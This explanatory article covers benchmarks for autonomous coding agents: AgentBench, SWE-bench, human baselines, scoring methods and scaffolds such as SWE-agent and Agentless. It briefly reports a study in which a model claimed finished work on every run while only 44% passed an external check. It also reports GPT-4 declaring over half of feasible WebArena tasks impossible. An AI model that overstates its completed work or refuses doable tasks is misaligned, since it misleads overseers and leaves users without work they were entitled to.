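# Benchmarks for Autonomous Software Agents: SWE-bench, AgentBench and Human-Calibrated Task Suites

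## What a software-agent benchmark is made of

A software-agent benchmark is a set of programming tasks that researchers use to measure how well an AI system works on its own at a computer. Each task comes with a working copy of some software. The system can read the files, run commands and change the code, and a program checks the result at the end. The system is an *agent*, meaning a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) that takes actions in an environment, sees the results and repeats this until it stops or runs out of budget. A *task suite* is a set of such tasks, with their environments and checking procedures, that researchers score as a whole.

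### One task, taken apart

In an invented example, a small Python program reminds library users the day before a book is due, and a user in Los Angeles reports that her reminders come a day late. Loans there end at six in the evening. A helper function deep in a file of date utilities converts that time to Greenwich time, where it is already the next morning, and then discards the hour. The program therefore stores a due date one day too late, which delays the reminder.

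To turn this bug into a benchmark task, a researcher can use the user's report as the instructions. The report describes the late reminders in two sentences and doesn't mention the helper function. The starting environment is a container, an isolated software environment that holds the code from before the repair, the right version of Python and a fixed amount of memory.

A language model only produces text, so a program called the *scaffold* connects it to that container. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with the report and a list of tools for searching files, opening and editing them, and running commands. The model replies with a command. The scaffold runs it, appends the output to the earlier text and sends everything back, and the model chooses its next command.

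In one possible run, the agent searches for "reminder", opens the file that sends the e-mails and subtracts a day from the date. This fixes the reminders for users in Los Angeles, but when the agent runs the program's existing tests, one fails because users in London now get theirs a day early. The agent reads the error message, undoes the edit, traces the date back to the helper function, fixes the bug there and stops.

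A 2026 notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, defines an agent system by the same two parts, a generative model and the scaffolding software that gives it tools. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. A leaderboard that lists only the model's name therefore omits the scaffold, which also contributed to the score.

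The budget can also affect results. In the example it might be fifty actions or thirty minutes, whichever runs out first, plus the container's memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that ran one Claude model with one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a suite of command-line tasks, and changed only the computing resources. The success rate rose by 6 percentage points between the tightest setting and no limit. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mostly prevented crashes. Beyond that, agents began to succeed with approaches that a smaller container would have ruled out, such as installing large software packages. Environments are also hard to keep running. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* mentions that OpenAI tested two of its models on only 477 of one suite's 500 tasks because of infrastructure problems.

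The next part is the *grader*, the procedure that determines whether an attempt succeeded. Here it consists of forty tests, short programs that call the reminder code and compare its output with the right answer. Two new tests, for Los Angeles and Honolulu, are hidden from the agent; both fail on the original code and pass once the fault is fixed. The other 38 passed before the repair and must still pass after it, so they would catch the London mistake. The researcher can check the task by running the grader on the *gold patch*, the human-written change that originally fixed the issue and now serves as the reference solution; if it fails, something is wrong with the task.

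The verdict depends on the final state of the code, not on the agent's closing message, and the two can differ a great deal. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes 1,750 recorded runs in which one model submitted finished work every time, but an external check accepted only 44% of it.

Each task is usually scored all or nothing, so an attempt that passes 39 of 40 tests counts as a failure. An agent's *resolve rate* on a suite is the percentage of tasks for which its code change passes every required test. Every task counts equally toward the rate, whether it would take a programmer five minutes or a day.

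The same agent can also pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, because a model's output varies. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs from three models and two scaffolds on one suite of bug-fixing tasks. Scores based on a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on which run they picked. Developers often report improvements of 2 or 3 points, so a single run may not be enough to tell an improvement from luck.

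### Earlier tests of single functions

Before agents, the usual test of a model's programming was much smaller. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 problems. For each problem, the model receives the first line of a Python function and a short description of what the function should do, and writes the rest. One problem is to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list. An average of 7.7 tests per problem check whether the answer works. Codex, the OpenAI model presented in the paper, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each.

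Running a model's code is a better way to grade it than the older method of comparing its text with a reference answer. Two programs can look different and do the same thing, and Chen and colleagues found that text-similarity scores for correct and incorrect solutions overlapped heavily. Agent benchmarks still grade code by running it.

HumanEval leaves out most of the library example. The description specifies the function, and the function is the whole task, so there is nothing to find. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a suite that turns real bug reports into tasks, criticized existing tests because their problems were mostly self-contained and took a few lines to solve, whereas fixing a real bug can mean searching a large codebase and working out how functions in different files affect one another. In the reminder program, the repair itself might be one line, but that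 line is hard to find when the report describes a symptom that appears in another file.

HumanEval also has no room for a second look. Chen and colleagues recognised that real programming involves repeated attempts and bug fixes, and they approximated this by drawing many answers from the model and counting a problem as solved if any of them passed. The measure is called pass@k. If a model produces $n$ answers to a problem and $c$ of them are correct, the estimated chance that a random selection of $k$ answers contains at least one correct one is

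$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that all $k$ selected answers are wrong. With 2 correct answers out of 10 and $k = 5$, the formula gives 78%. The more obvious calculation, $1 - 0.8^5$, uses the 20% success rate directly and gives 67%. Its estimates are too low on average.

A version of Codex with further training on single functions solved 37.7% of problems with one answer per problem and 77.5% with a hundred. The second figure counts a problem as solved if any of the hundred answers passes the tests. It does not measure the model's ability to correct itself, because the model produced each answer independently, without learning from earlier failures. When the researchers instead chose the answer to which the model gave the highest average probability, without using the tests, the share solved was 44.5%.

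An agent, by contrast, can learn from an error message, as in the London case, but it can also build on its own mistake for the next twenty steps. *InterCode* (2023) is an early benchmark built around this cycle of writing, running and revising code. Some evidence suggests that feedback changes which models do best. In *When Benchmarks Talk* (2025), the ranking of models on three sets of coding problems shifted once the models received feedback and could try again. The problems were short, so the results apply to recovering from mistakes and hardly at all to finding a fault in a large codebase.

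Pass@k can only rise with more attempts, so it is a poor measure for users who need an agent to work every time. Anthropic pairs it with the probability that all $k$ attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts succeeds three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

### From a score to a claim

People use an agent's resolve rate of, say, 60% to support at least three claims: that the agent passed these tests, that it can do this kind of task, and that it can do the job. These claims are easy to confuse, but they need quite different evidence.

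The claim that the agent passed these tests is close to a matter of record, provided that the grader worked as intended and the report states the model, scaffold, budget and number of runs.

Saying that the agent can do this kind of task is a claim about tasks outside the suite. A statistical report from NIST, the US standards agency, offers a way to estimate this wider "generalized accuracy". Evaluators tend to confuse it with accuracy on the benchmark's own questions, as the commentary site Future Ethics explains. But statistics can't settle what the "kind" of task is. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that many descriptions fit the same successes but imply different results on new cases. An agent that fixes the reminder program and 119 others might be good at repairing software in general, or only at repairing well-known Python programs whose users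 write clear reports. Evaluators can't tell which is true from the suite unless it contains some obscure programs and some muddled reports.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the ability that people say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of it. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) sets out an argument-based view, in which validity belongs to an interpretation of a score rather than to the test. The same score can therefore be good evidence about repairing Python programs and poor evidence about designing new ones.

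*Contamination* is a model's exposure to benchmark tasks or solutions before researchers test it on them. If the repaired reminder program was in the model's training data, the agent may reproduce the fix without diagnosing the bug. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) likens contamination to showing students the problems and solutions before an exam.

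A suite can also stop being useful through *saturation*, the state in which leading models score so near the attainable maximum that the suite no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives HumanEval as an example and adds that saturation is not a fault in itself, since on a valid test it may simply mean that models have mastered the task.

Saying that the agent can do the job is a much larger claim. Someone who maintains the reminder program also decides which reports deserve attention, asks users what they meant, reviews other people's changes and has to keep working with the code next year. Little of this is easy to test automatically. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, warns that choosing to automate grading can itself favour abilities that a machine can readily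 score. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks.

Reynolds argues that two sound studies do not automatically make a sound chain. One study may support the step from a benchmark score to an ability, and another, such as a company's trial of a coding assistant in its own teams, may support the step from that ability to useful work. Together they may still not support the step from the score to useful work, because they may involve different systems, tasks or conditions. The benchmark may have tested a model in a bare scaffold on public code, while the company tested a finished product on private code with an engineer checking each change. A successful trial is evidence that the product works in that company, but it doesn't show that the benchmark score predicted the result. The company may not need the benchmark at all for its decision.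 Reynolds's cautionary case comes from law, where vendors advertised research tools as free of invented content based on how they had built them, and a later evaluation found such content in more than 17% of queries.

### Who relies on the scores

AI laboratories are the most visible users. Akhtar and colleagues counted 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published with their models between January 2022 and November 2025. Laboratories also use the scores internally. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, evaluation results inform the company's decisions about deployment and safety, including those under the Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks from its models. A score that is too low may hide a dangerous ability, and one that is too high may lead safety researchers to work on the wrong problem.

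Buyers also use benchmark results, often with less information about how the test was run. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the readers of evaluation reports. Anthropic notes that the top entries on coding leaderboards are often only a few percentage points apart, and advises scepticism about any lead below 3 points unless the test configurations are documented and match.

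Forecasters want to know how fast agents' abilities are growing, and OpenAI counts forecasting autonomous software engineering among the purposes of its Preparedness Framework. Resolve rates are awkward for this because they cannot exceed 100%, and a rise from 40% to 60% on one suite has no obvious equivalent on a harder one. This is part of the reason later researchers timed skilled people on the same tasks as the agents.

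## 2023: AgentBench tests language models in eight environments

By the summer of 2023, developers had connected GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to scaffolds such as AutoGPT that let it work towards a goal over many steps. Most tests of agents used only one kind of environment, so it was hard to say how well this worked. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 language models in eight environments: three involving code or data, three games and two kinds of website.

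AgentBench uses a deliberately simple scaffold. In each turn the model writes a short thought and one action, and it has one attempt at each task. When the conversation exceeds roughly 3,500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the scaffold drops the oldest turns but keeps the instructions.

### Eight environments and their measures

The last two columns of the table give the average score of all 27 models and the score of GPT-4, on a scale from 0 to 100.

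| Environment | What the agent sees | What it does | Measure | Average | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Output of a Linux terminal | Runs commands | Tasks solved | 10.8 | 42.4 |
| Database | Output of a MySQL database | Writes queries in the language SQL | Tasks solved | 13.0 | 32.0 |
| Knowledge graph | Query results from Freebase, a store of some 3 billion facts | Calls seven query tools | F1 (overlap with the correct answers) | 13.9 | 58.8 |
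| Card game | The state of a battle between two teams of fish | Picks a fish, a move and a target | 0.7 × win rate + 0.3 × damage rate | 12.0 | 74.5 |
| Lateral-thinking puzzles | An odd story, then "yes", "no" or "irrelevant" | Asks questions | Key points of the solution guessed | 3.5 | 16.6 |
| Household tasks | A room described in text | Picks from a list of actions | Tasks solved | 13.0 | 78.0 |
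| Web shopping | Simplified pages of a simulated shop | Searches, clicks and buys | Match between purchase and request | 30.7 | 61.1 |
| Web browsing | Parts of a saved web page | Clicks, types or selects | Single steps correct | 11.6 | 29.0 |

Only three of the eight measures are plain success rates. Knowledge graph questions can have several right answers, so they are scored by F1, which combines the share of the agent's answers that are right with the share of the right answers that it found. An agent that names two of four correct people and nobody else scores 67. Web shopping also gives partial credit. If a request specifies two attributes, a size, and a maximum price, an agent that buys the right kind of product in the wrong size but meets the other three requirements scores 75.

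The web browsing score is the percentage of steps at which the agent made the same choice as a person. Liu and colleagues chose this measure because even the best models completed fewer than 10% of whole tasks. GPT-4's 29 in web browsing therefore can't be compared directly with its 78 in the household environment, where it completed 39 of 50 tasks.

Grading the puzzles requires understanding language, so GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, hosts them and decides which key points the agent has guessed. It was more lenient than human judges on two secondary measures, especially towards open models. On the main measure, the team considered it as good as a human judge.

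### One operating-system task

Before each operating-system task, the model reads a short solved example in which an agent must count the files in `/etc`, the directory where Linux keeps its settings. The agent first runs `ls /etc` to list the files, but the list is too long, so the scaffold cuts it off and adds a note about the cut. After reading the note, the agent counts the files with `ls -1 /etc | wc -l`, which prints one name per line and counts the lines. The output is 220, which the agent submits as its answer in its third turn, ending the run.

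In a real task, the grader runs a series of short scripts. Each script receives the agent's answer and the output of the scripts before it, and the agent succeeds only if all of them finish without an error. In some tasks, the agent must change the system instead of giving an answer, such as by making every file in a directory read-only except the user's own. The scripts then check the files directly. An agent that is still working after eight turns fails.

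Even the question about `/etc` is ambiguous. The command counts subdirectories as well as files and skips hidden files, so an agent that took "files" literally would get a different number. Whoever writes such a task has to decide what the question means and state that in the instructions.

This is partly why tasks take a lot of work to write. For the operating system environment, eight annotators trained in programming started from 6,000 questions on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and spent about two hours on each problem they turned into a task. They produced about half of the tasks this way. GPT-4 generated most of the rest, and the team kept those whose reference solution passed the check.

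### Results in 2023

Eight of the models were commercial and available only through their developers' servers. The other 19 were open, so anyone could download and run them. Liu and colleagues combined each model's results in the eight environments into an overall score, which averages about 1 across all 27 models. The commercial models averaged 2.15 and the open ones 0.51. GPT-4 led with 4.01 and came first in six environments. The best open model, Code Llama 34B, scored 0.96, less than the weakest commercial model, although some developers were claiming at the time that open models had caught up with GPT-3.5.

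The gap between commercial and open models is large, but openness may not be the cause. The team only had the resources to run open models with up to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the commercial developers didn't disclose the sizes of theirs. Size alone didn't explain the scores among the open models either, since Llama 2 scored almost the same with 13 billion parameters (0.77) as with 70 billion (0.78). Vicuna 13B, which has the same base model as the smaller Llama 2 but was trained on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, scored 0.93.

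GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each came first in an environment whose tasks they had helped to write. GPT-4 generated many of the operating-system tasks, and GPT-3.5 helped to write and rephrase the database tasks, where it finished ahead of GPT-4. This may be a coincidence, as both models also led in environments where they had written nothing, but a model might well find its own phrasing easier to follow.

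Liu and colleagues sorted the runs by how they ended. A run could end normally or stop because the agent broke the required format, chose an action that didn't exist, ran out of turns or, rarely, exceeded the model's context limit. The causes differed greatly between environments. In the database environment, 53.3% of runs ended with a format error, and the rules allowed no second try. Asked to change a sports team's capacity to 45,000, GPT-4 explained the relevant SQL statement in general terms and said it would now run it, but never wrote it out. It therefore failed the task, though it may have been able to produce the correct statement.

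In the household environment, 64.1% of runs ended with an invalid action. Most runs in the puzzles (82.5%) and the knowledge graph (67.9%) ran out of turns, in some cases because the agent kept repeating the same actions. In one household task, the agent had to put a clean bar of soap on the countertop. GPT-3.5 opened the first cabinet, found only a cloth and closed it. It then tried to examine the second cabinet without walking over to it, so the environment described the first one again. GPT-3.5 apologised for the confusion, reopened the first cabinet and repeated the cycle until the run ended. GPT-4 searched the whole bathroom and wrongly reported that there was no soap, then looked on the countertop and found it there. It washed the soap and put it back.

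These categories describe only how runs ended, not why they produced wrong results. In the operating system environment, 75% of runs ended normally, but the average success rate was 10.8%, so about six in seven of the runs that ended normally produced a wrong result.

### The overall score

A simple average of the eight scores would depend heavily on web shopping, where most models did fairly well, and hardly at all on the puzzles, where most got almost nothing. Liu and colleagues therefore divide each score by the average for that environment before they combine them. If $s_e$ is a model's score in environment $e$ and $\bar{s}_e$ is the average of the 27 models there, the overall score is

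$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{e=1}^{8}\frac{s_e}{\bar{s}_e}$$

Dividing each score by the environment's average can change the ranking. Suppose there are only two environments, A and B, with average scores of 40 and 5. Model X scores 60 in A and 5 in B, and model Y scores 40 and 10. X has the higher raw mean, 32.5 to 25. After division, X has 60/40 = 1.5 and 5/5 = 1, while Y has 1 and 2, so Y has the higher mean, 1.5 to 1.25.

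Y's lead depends on the other models in the study. If they had done better in B, raising the average there to 20, X would have 1.5 and 0.25, and Y would have 1 and 0.5. X would lead again, by 0.875 to 0.75, even though neither model had changed.

| | A | B | Raw mean | Overall, if B's average is 5 | Overall, if B's average is 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 60 | 5 | **32.5** | 1.25 | **0.875** |
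| Model Y | 40 | 10 | 25 | **1.5** | 0.75 |

The same thing happens in the real results. Google's chat-bison has a higher raw mean than Anthropic's Claude Instant, 20.5 to 19.7, but a lower overall score, 1.39 to 1.60. The puzzle scores, 12.6 for Claude Instant and 4.4 for chat-bison, are enough to explain this. Because the average puzzle score was only 3.5, one point in the puzzles counts almost nine times as much as one point in web shopping. Each model's puzzle score comes from 50 games judged by GPT-3.5, which is weak evidence for a ranking.

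Liu and colleagues froze the 27-model averages so that later models would get comparable scores, but this ties the scale to a group made up mostly of small open models from 2023. Researchers have since tried ways of combining results other than dividing by an average.

### Comparing agents with people

An overall score of 4.01 means that GPT-4 did about four times as well as the average model in the study. It doesn't show whether the tasks GPT-4 failed were difficult, badly written or impossible. Liu and colleagues report no human success rate, so a reader can't tell whether GPT-4's 16.6 in the puzzles is poor or respectable.

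Two other suites from 2023 did report how often people succeed. One is WebArena (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023), built at Carnegie Mellon University, which has 812 tasks on working copies of websites, including a shop, a forum and a platform for software projects. Unlike AgentBench's browsing environment, it grades the outcome, such as whether a post appeared in the right forum, so an agent can complete the task in any way. Five computer science graduate students attempted one task from each of 170 templates. They succeeded on 78.24%, taking 110 seconds on average. The best GPT-4 agent succeeded on 14.41%.

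The two figures come from slightly different conditions. The students, like the agents in the main runs, were told to stop if a task was impossible. With that instruction, GPT-4 declared more than half of the feasible tasks impossible and scored only 11.70%. Its higher score comes from a run without the instruction. The students scored at least five times as high as GPT-4 did in either run.

In November 2023, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues presented *GAIA*, a set of 466 questions with short factual answers that usually take some searching to find. One question is how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, according to a US government website. People answered 92% of the questions correctly, while GPT-4 answered 15%, even with plugins the researchers had picked by hand. The gap widened with difficulty. According to a table in *MMAC-Copilot* (2024), the human rate fell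 only from 93.9% on the easiest questions to 87.3% on the hardest, while GPT-4's fell from 30.3% to zero.

Unlike a model average, a human success rate shows that people can do the tasks as written. When people answer 92% of the questions correctly and an agent answers 15%, most of the agent's failures must be due to the agent rather than the questions. The human rate also doesn't change when stronger models are released. The best agent in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) answered 64.8% of GAIA's public questions correctly. Readers can still roughly compare that with the human rate of 92%, while an average of 2023 models would be of little use as a baseline.

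Human scores depend heavily, however, on who the people were and how the researchers selected the tasks. GAIA's 92% comes from the paid annotators who checked the questions. Two of them answered each new question independently, and the team repaired or removed the questions on which people disagreed, about a third of the total. This is a sensible way to remove ambiguous questions, but it also favours questions that people find easy to agree on.

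A human success rate well below 100% is harder to interpret. *WebATLAS* (2025) treats WebArena's 78% as evidence that many of its tasks cannot be done, and uses a quality-controlled subset of 165 tasks. Zhou and colleagues' own review of the failures suggests that the students were at least partly responsible. Half of the failures came from misreading the request, such as giving a distance when the task asked for a travel time, or from leaving the answer or the work incomplete. In the other half, the results were further from correct, and some of those tasks may have been faulty.

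Neither human rate accounts for how long the work took. Mialon and colleagues mention that people needed from 6 minutes for the simplest questions to 17 minutes for the most complex, but human time became central only in later suites, RE-Bench and HCAST.

### AgentBench since 2023

The conference version of the paper, by Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), added two newer models. Claude 3 Opus scored 3.11 and the Chinese model GLM-4 scored 2.89, both below the 2023 version of GPT-4. The team also released the test tasks, which it had initially withheld. This makes the results easier to check but contamination more likely.

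Keeping eight environments running proved difficult. The Tsinghua group behind the suite warns in its code repository, THUDM's *AgentBench*, that the online service for the knowledge graph has become unstable, and advises users to set up their own copy. The group's October 2025 version covers only five environments, leaving out the card game, the puzzles and web browsing. In this version, models act through structured function calls instead of typing commands in a prescribed format. Because many of the 2023 failures were format errors, scores from the two versions are not comparable.

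*AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey, lists AgentBench among the widely used agent benchmarks. Researchers now also train models in its environments. In *AgentRL*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained open models by trial and error in the five remaining environments, where the models clearly outperformed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. This reverses the 2023 gap between open and commercial models, but the comparison favours the open models because they had trained in the test environments and the researchers could not train the commercial ones.

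In 2023, Mialon and colleagues raised a related concern that a suite of closed environments might measure how well a model has learned particular interfaces rather than how well it would cope in the real world. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) uses AgentBench's environments to examine this question for agents trained on recorded runs. Zhang and colleagues offer some evidence that the training carries over for their own models, which also improved on BFCL-v3, a function-calling test they had not been trained on.

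## 2023: SWE-bench turns GitHub issues into tasks

Jimenez and colleagues at Princeton and the University of Chicago published SWE-bench in October 2023. It takes its tasks from work that programmers had already done on GitHub, a website where they store and discuss code. This avoids the slow process of writing tasks by hand, as AgentBench's annotators did. Each GitHub project has a *repository*, which holds its code and earlier versions of it. Someone who finds a bug or wants a new feature opens an *issue*, and a programmer with a solution submits a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes. If the project's maintainers approve the changes, they merge them into the code.

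An issue and the pull request that resolved it provide nearly everything a benchmark task needs. The issue describes the problem, the repository still has the code from before the fix, and the pull request contains a solution the maintainers accepted. Many pull requests also add tests for the new behaviour.

### From 93,139 pull requests to 2,294 tasks

The team started from the most downloaded Python packages of August 2023 and picked 12 repositories, including Django (for building websites), Matplotlib (for charts), SymPy (for algebra) and Astropy (for astronomy). They chose popular projects because these tend to have better tests and clearer rules for contributors. Together, the 12 repositories had 93,139 pull requests.

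A script first filtered the pull requests by their attributes, without running any of their code. It kept a pull request if the maintainers had merged it, if its text named an issue it resolved (with a phrase such as "fixes #24"), and if it changed a file with a word like "test" in its path. That left 11,407 candidates.

The script then split each pull request into two patches, which are files that list the lines to add and remove. Changes to test files went into the *test patch*, and all other changes went into the *gold patch*. The issue's title and text became the instructions. The team left out comments posted after work on the fix began, because they might give away the solution.

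The last filter ran the code. An old version of Django may need an old version of Python, so the researchers set up a working environment by hand for each release of each project. In each environment, a script installed the code from before the fix, added the test patch and ran the tests. It then applied the gold patch and ran the same tests again.

Comparing the two runs gives the two groups of tests that SWE-bench uses for grading. *Fail-to-pass tests* fail before the fix and pass after it, so they check whether a change resolves the issue. *Pass-to-pass tests* pass both times, so they check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. In the invented library task, the hidden tests for Los Angeles and Honolulu are fail-to-pass, and the other 38 are pass-to-pass.

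The team discarded a candidate if it had no fail-to-pass test or if the code didn't install and run. They also tried to remove tasks whose tests call a function or class that the gold patch introduces, since a solver can't be expected to guess its name. OpenAI later found that some of these tasks remained.

In the end, 2,294 tasks remained, about one in forty of the original pull requests. Django supplied 850 of them and SymPy 386, so these two projects account for more than half of a SWE-bench score. Flask, another tool for websites, supplied 11.

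The median task has an issue of 140 words and a codebase of almost 400,000 lines, and its gold patch changes about 15 lines in a single function. It has 51 pass-to-pass tests and one fail-to-pass test. Because 60% of the tasks have only one fail-to-pass test, whether a patch counts as a solution often depends on a single test. The pass-to-pass tests all come from the test files that the pull request changed, so damage to a distant part of the program can go unnoticed.

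### One task from issue to verdict

One of the Astropy tasks concerns QDP files, the data format of a plotting program also called QDP. The program ignores case, but Astropy's reader accepts only uppercase commands. The user who opened the issue included a short file that begins with `read serr 1 2` and the error message it produced. The user added that many people write QDP files by hand, so the reader shouldn't require uppercase.

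An agent attempting this task gets the text of the issue and Astropy's code from just before the fix. It doesn't get the gold patch, the test patch or the list of tests used for grading. It can run the tests that were already in the repository, but it has to work out which ones are relevant.

The gold patch changes two lines in one file. One change makes the reader ignore case when identifying a line's type. The other lets it accept "no" as well as "NO" as the marker for a missing value.

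To grade an attempt, a script restores the original code, adds the test patch and applies the agent's patch. If that patch has a formatting mistake, the script tries once to repair it. It then runs the tests. This task has one fail-to-pass test and eight pass-to-pass tests, and all nine must pass. A test that produces no result counts as a failure.

Anthropic's Claude 2 found the pattern that the reader uses to recognise commands and changed `READ [TS]ERR` to `read [ts]err`. The reader then matched only lowercase commands, so the uppercase ones that had worked before no longer did. The patch failed the fail-to-pass test and some of the pass-to-pass tests, so the task counts as unresolved.

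### First results

The 2023 SWE-bench experiments didn't use agents, although the benchmark later became the best-known test of software agents. Each model received one prompt and generated one patch. It couldn't open another file, run the code or try again.

No model could read a whole codebase at once, so Jimenez and colleagues chose which files to include in the prompt using BM25, a standard search method that ranks files by the words they share with the issue. With this set-up, Claude 2 resolved the most tasks, at 1.96%, while ChatGPT-3.5 resolved 0.17%. To save money, the team ran GPT-4 on only a quarter of the tasks, and it resolved none of them.

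The search was partly to blame. In almost half of the tasks, BM25 found none of the files that the gold patch edits when the prompt had room for 27,000 tokens of files. Longer prompts included more of the right files, but the models did worse. Claude 2's resolve rate fell from 1.96% with 13,000 tokens to 1.22% with 50,000, apparently because it struggled to find the relevant lines among so much other code.

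To separate finding the bug from fixing it, the researchers also gave the models exactly the files that the gold patch edits. They called this the "oracle" setting, since a programmer wouldn't normally know these files in advance. Claude 2 resolved 4.8% of the tasks in this setting, and 5.9% when the researchers also cut the files down to the edited lines and 15 lines on either side.

Many failures were format errors, like those in AgentBench, and had little to do with understanding the bug. In the BM25 setting, only 43% of Claude 2's patches were well-formed enough for the script to apply. The table shows the outcomes of 1,078 Claude 2 patches that did apply in the oracle setting.

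| | All fail-to-pass tests pass | Some pass | None pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pass-to-pass tests pass | 110 (resolved) | 15 | 471 |
| At least one pass-to-pass test fails | 26 | 20 | 436 |

Most patches (84%) didn't fix a single fail-to-pass test, and 45% broke something that had worked before.

The models might have seen some of the fixes during training, so Jimenez and colleagues compared results on issues from before 2023 with results on issues from 2023. In the oracle setting, Claude 2 resolved 4.9% of the older issues and 4.2% of the newer ones. The team found this reassuring, but the 2023 figure is based on only about ten resolved tasks.

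### SWE-agent and Agentless raise the scores in 2024

In March 2024 the team released SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 tasks that are more self-contained and cost less to run. Much of that year's progress is easiest to follow through Lite scores.

Several of the same researchers then built a scaffold that let the model act. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, started from the idea that programmers work with editors designed for people, while models had to make do with a plain command line. A model can't skim, and everything on its screen takes up room in its prompt. They therefore designed a set of commands for it, which they called an *agent-computer interface*:

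- A search command lists at most 50 matches. If there are more, it asks the agent for a narrower search.
- A file viewer shows 100 lines at a time, with line numbers.
- An edit command replaces a range of lines and shows the result. If the edit would introduce a syntax error, the command rejects it and explains why.

The scaffold also shortens output to a single line once five newer results have come in. A run ends when the agent submits its work or has spent $4.

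With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent resolved 12.47% of the full SWE-bench, or 286 tasks. The best retrieval system had resolved 3.8%, and GPT-4 Turbo with retrieval had resolved 1.31%. On Lite, the researchers also tested GPT-4 Turbo with an ordinary command line, which lets readers see where the improvement came from.

| Set-up | Model | Resolved on Lite |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 retrieval, one reply | GPT-4 Turbo | 2.7% |
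| Agent with an ordinary command line | GPT-4 Turbo | 11.0% |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4 Turbo | 18.0% |
| SWE-agent | GPT-4o | 18.3% |
| Agentless | GPT-4o | 32.0% |

Letting the agent explore the repository and run code added about 8 percentage points, and the special commands added another 7. Removing the edit command lowered the score to 10.3%, and showing whole files instead of 100 lines lowered it to 12.7%. A search tool modelled on ordinary code editors, which showed matches one by one, did worse (12.0%) than no search tool (15.7%), because the agent tended to go through every match until it used up its budget or context window. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, since one percentage point on Lite is only three tasks.

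The agent usually began by writing a short script to reproduce the bug or by searching for the relevant code, and then alternated between editing code and running it. Successful runs tended to be shorter, with a median of 12 steps, while unsuccessful ones averaged 21, so Yang and colleagues doubted that a larger budget would help much.

A few months later, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) at the University of Illinois asked whether the model needed to choose its own actions. *Agentless* describes a pipeline in which a program fixes the order of the steps and the model only carries them out, so the system isn't an agent by the definition used here.

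Agentless first locates the code to change. GPT-4o reads the issue and a list of the project's file names, and picks the files that seem likely to need changes, helped by a similarity search. It then reads an outline of the top three files, which lists their classes and functions without the code inside, and chooses the relevant parts. Finally, it reads those parts in full and marks the places to edit. The pipeline repeats this last step four times and generates ten patches each time, for a total of 40 candidates.

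The pipeline then chooses among the candidate patches. The model writes tests to reproduce the bug, and the pipeline keeps only those that reproduce it on the original code. It then runs the project's existing tests on every candidate and keeps the patches that break the fewest. Of these, it prefers patches that also pass the new test, and it submits the most common one.

Agentless resolved 96 of Lite's 300 tasks at an average cost of $0.70 per task, while SWE-agent with the same model resolved 55 at $2.53 per task. Much of the advantage came from the tests the model wrote. When the pipeline chose the most common patch without running tests, it resolved 77 tasks, and the existing tests raised this only to 81. For 126 tasks, at least one of the 40 candidate patches was correct, so better selection alone could have added 30 more.

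Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps, had beaten every open-source agent, so a high SWE-bench score did not necessarily show that a model works well on its own. Several commercial systems still scored higher, up to 43%, though their makers disclosed little about how they worked. Xia and colleagues also found that these systems did better than Agentless when the issue gave no clue about the bug's location, where searching freely should help most. OpenAI nevertheless used Agentless to report coding results for GPT-4o and its o1 models.

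Elaborate scaffolds became less necessary as models improved. According to the SWE-bench website, mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of 100 lines of Python that gives the model only a command line, reached 65% in July 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 human-checked tasks. The SWE-bench team now runs every model in this scaffold for one of its rankings because, it says, the original aim was mainly to evaluate language models, not the systems around them. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) reports that the best score on SWE-bench Lite was 60.3% by September 2025.

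### What the design gained and what it assumes

SWE-bench's tasks are closer to a programmer's work than those of earlier suites. The issues come from real users, and the code is software that people install. Older benchmarks for automatic program repair usually supply a test that exposes the bug, as Martinez and Franch point out. SWE-bench withholds that test, which a programmer reading a new bug report doesn't have either.

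Grading needs no human judge, so researchers anywhere can score thousands of patches by the same rule. The suite is also easy to extend because scripts handle most steps other than setting up the environments. The scripts can collect issues newer than a model's training data. The SWE-bench team has since published 300 tasks from 42 repositories in nine programming languages, and 480 tasks with images.

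All this depends on a questionable assumption: that tests which a programmer wrote to check one particular fix can judge every other fix.

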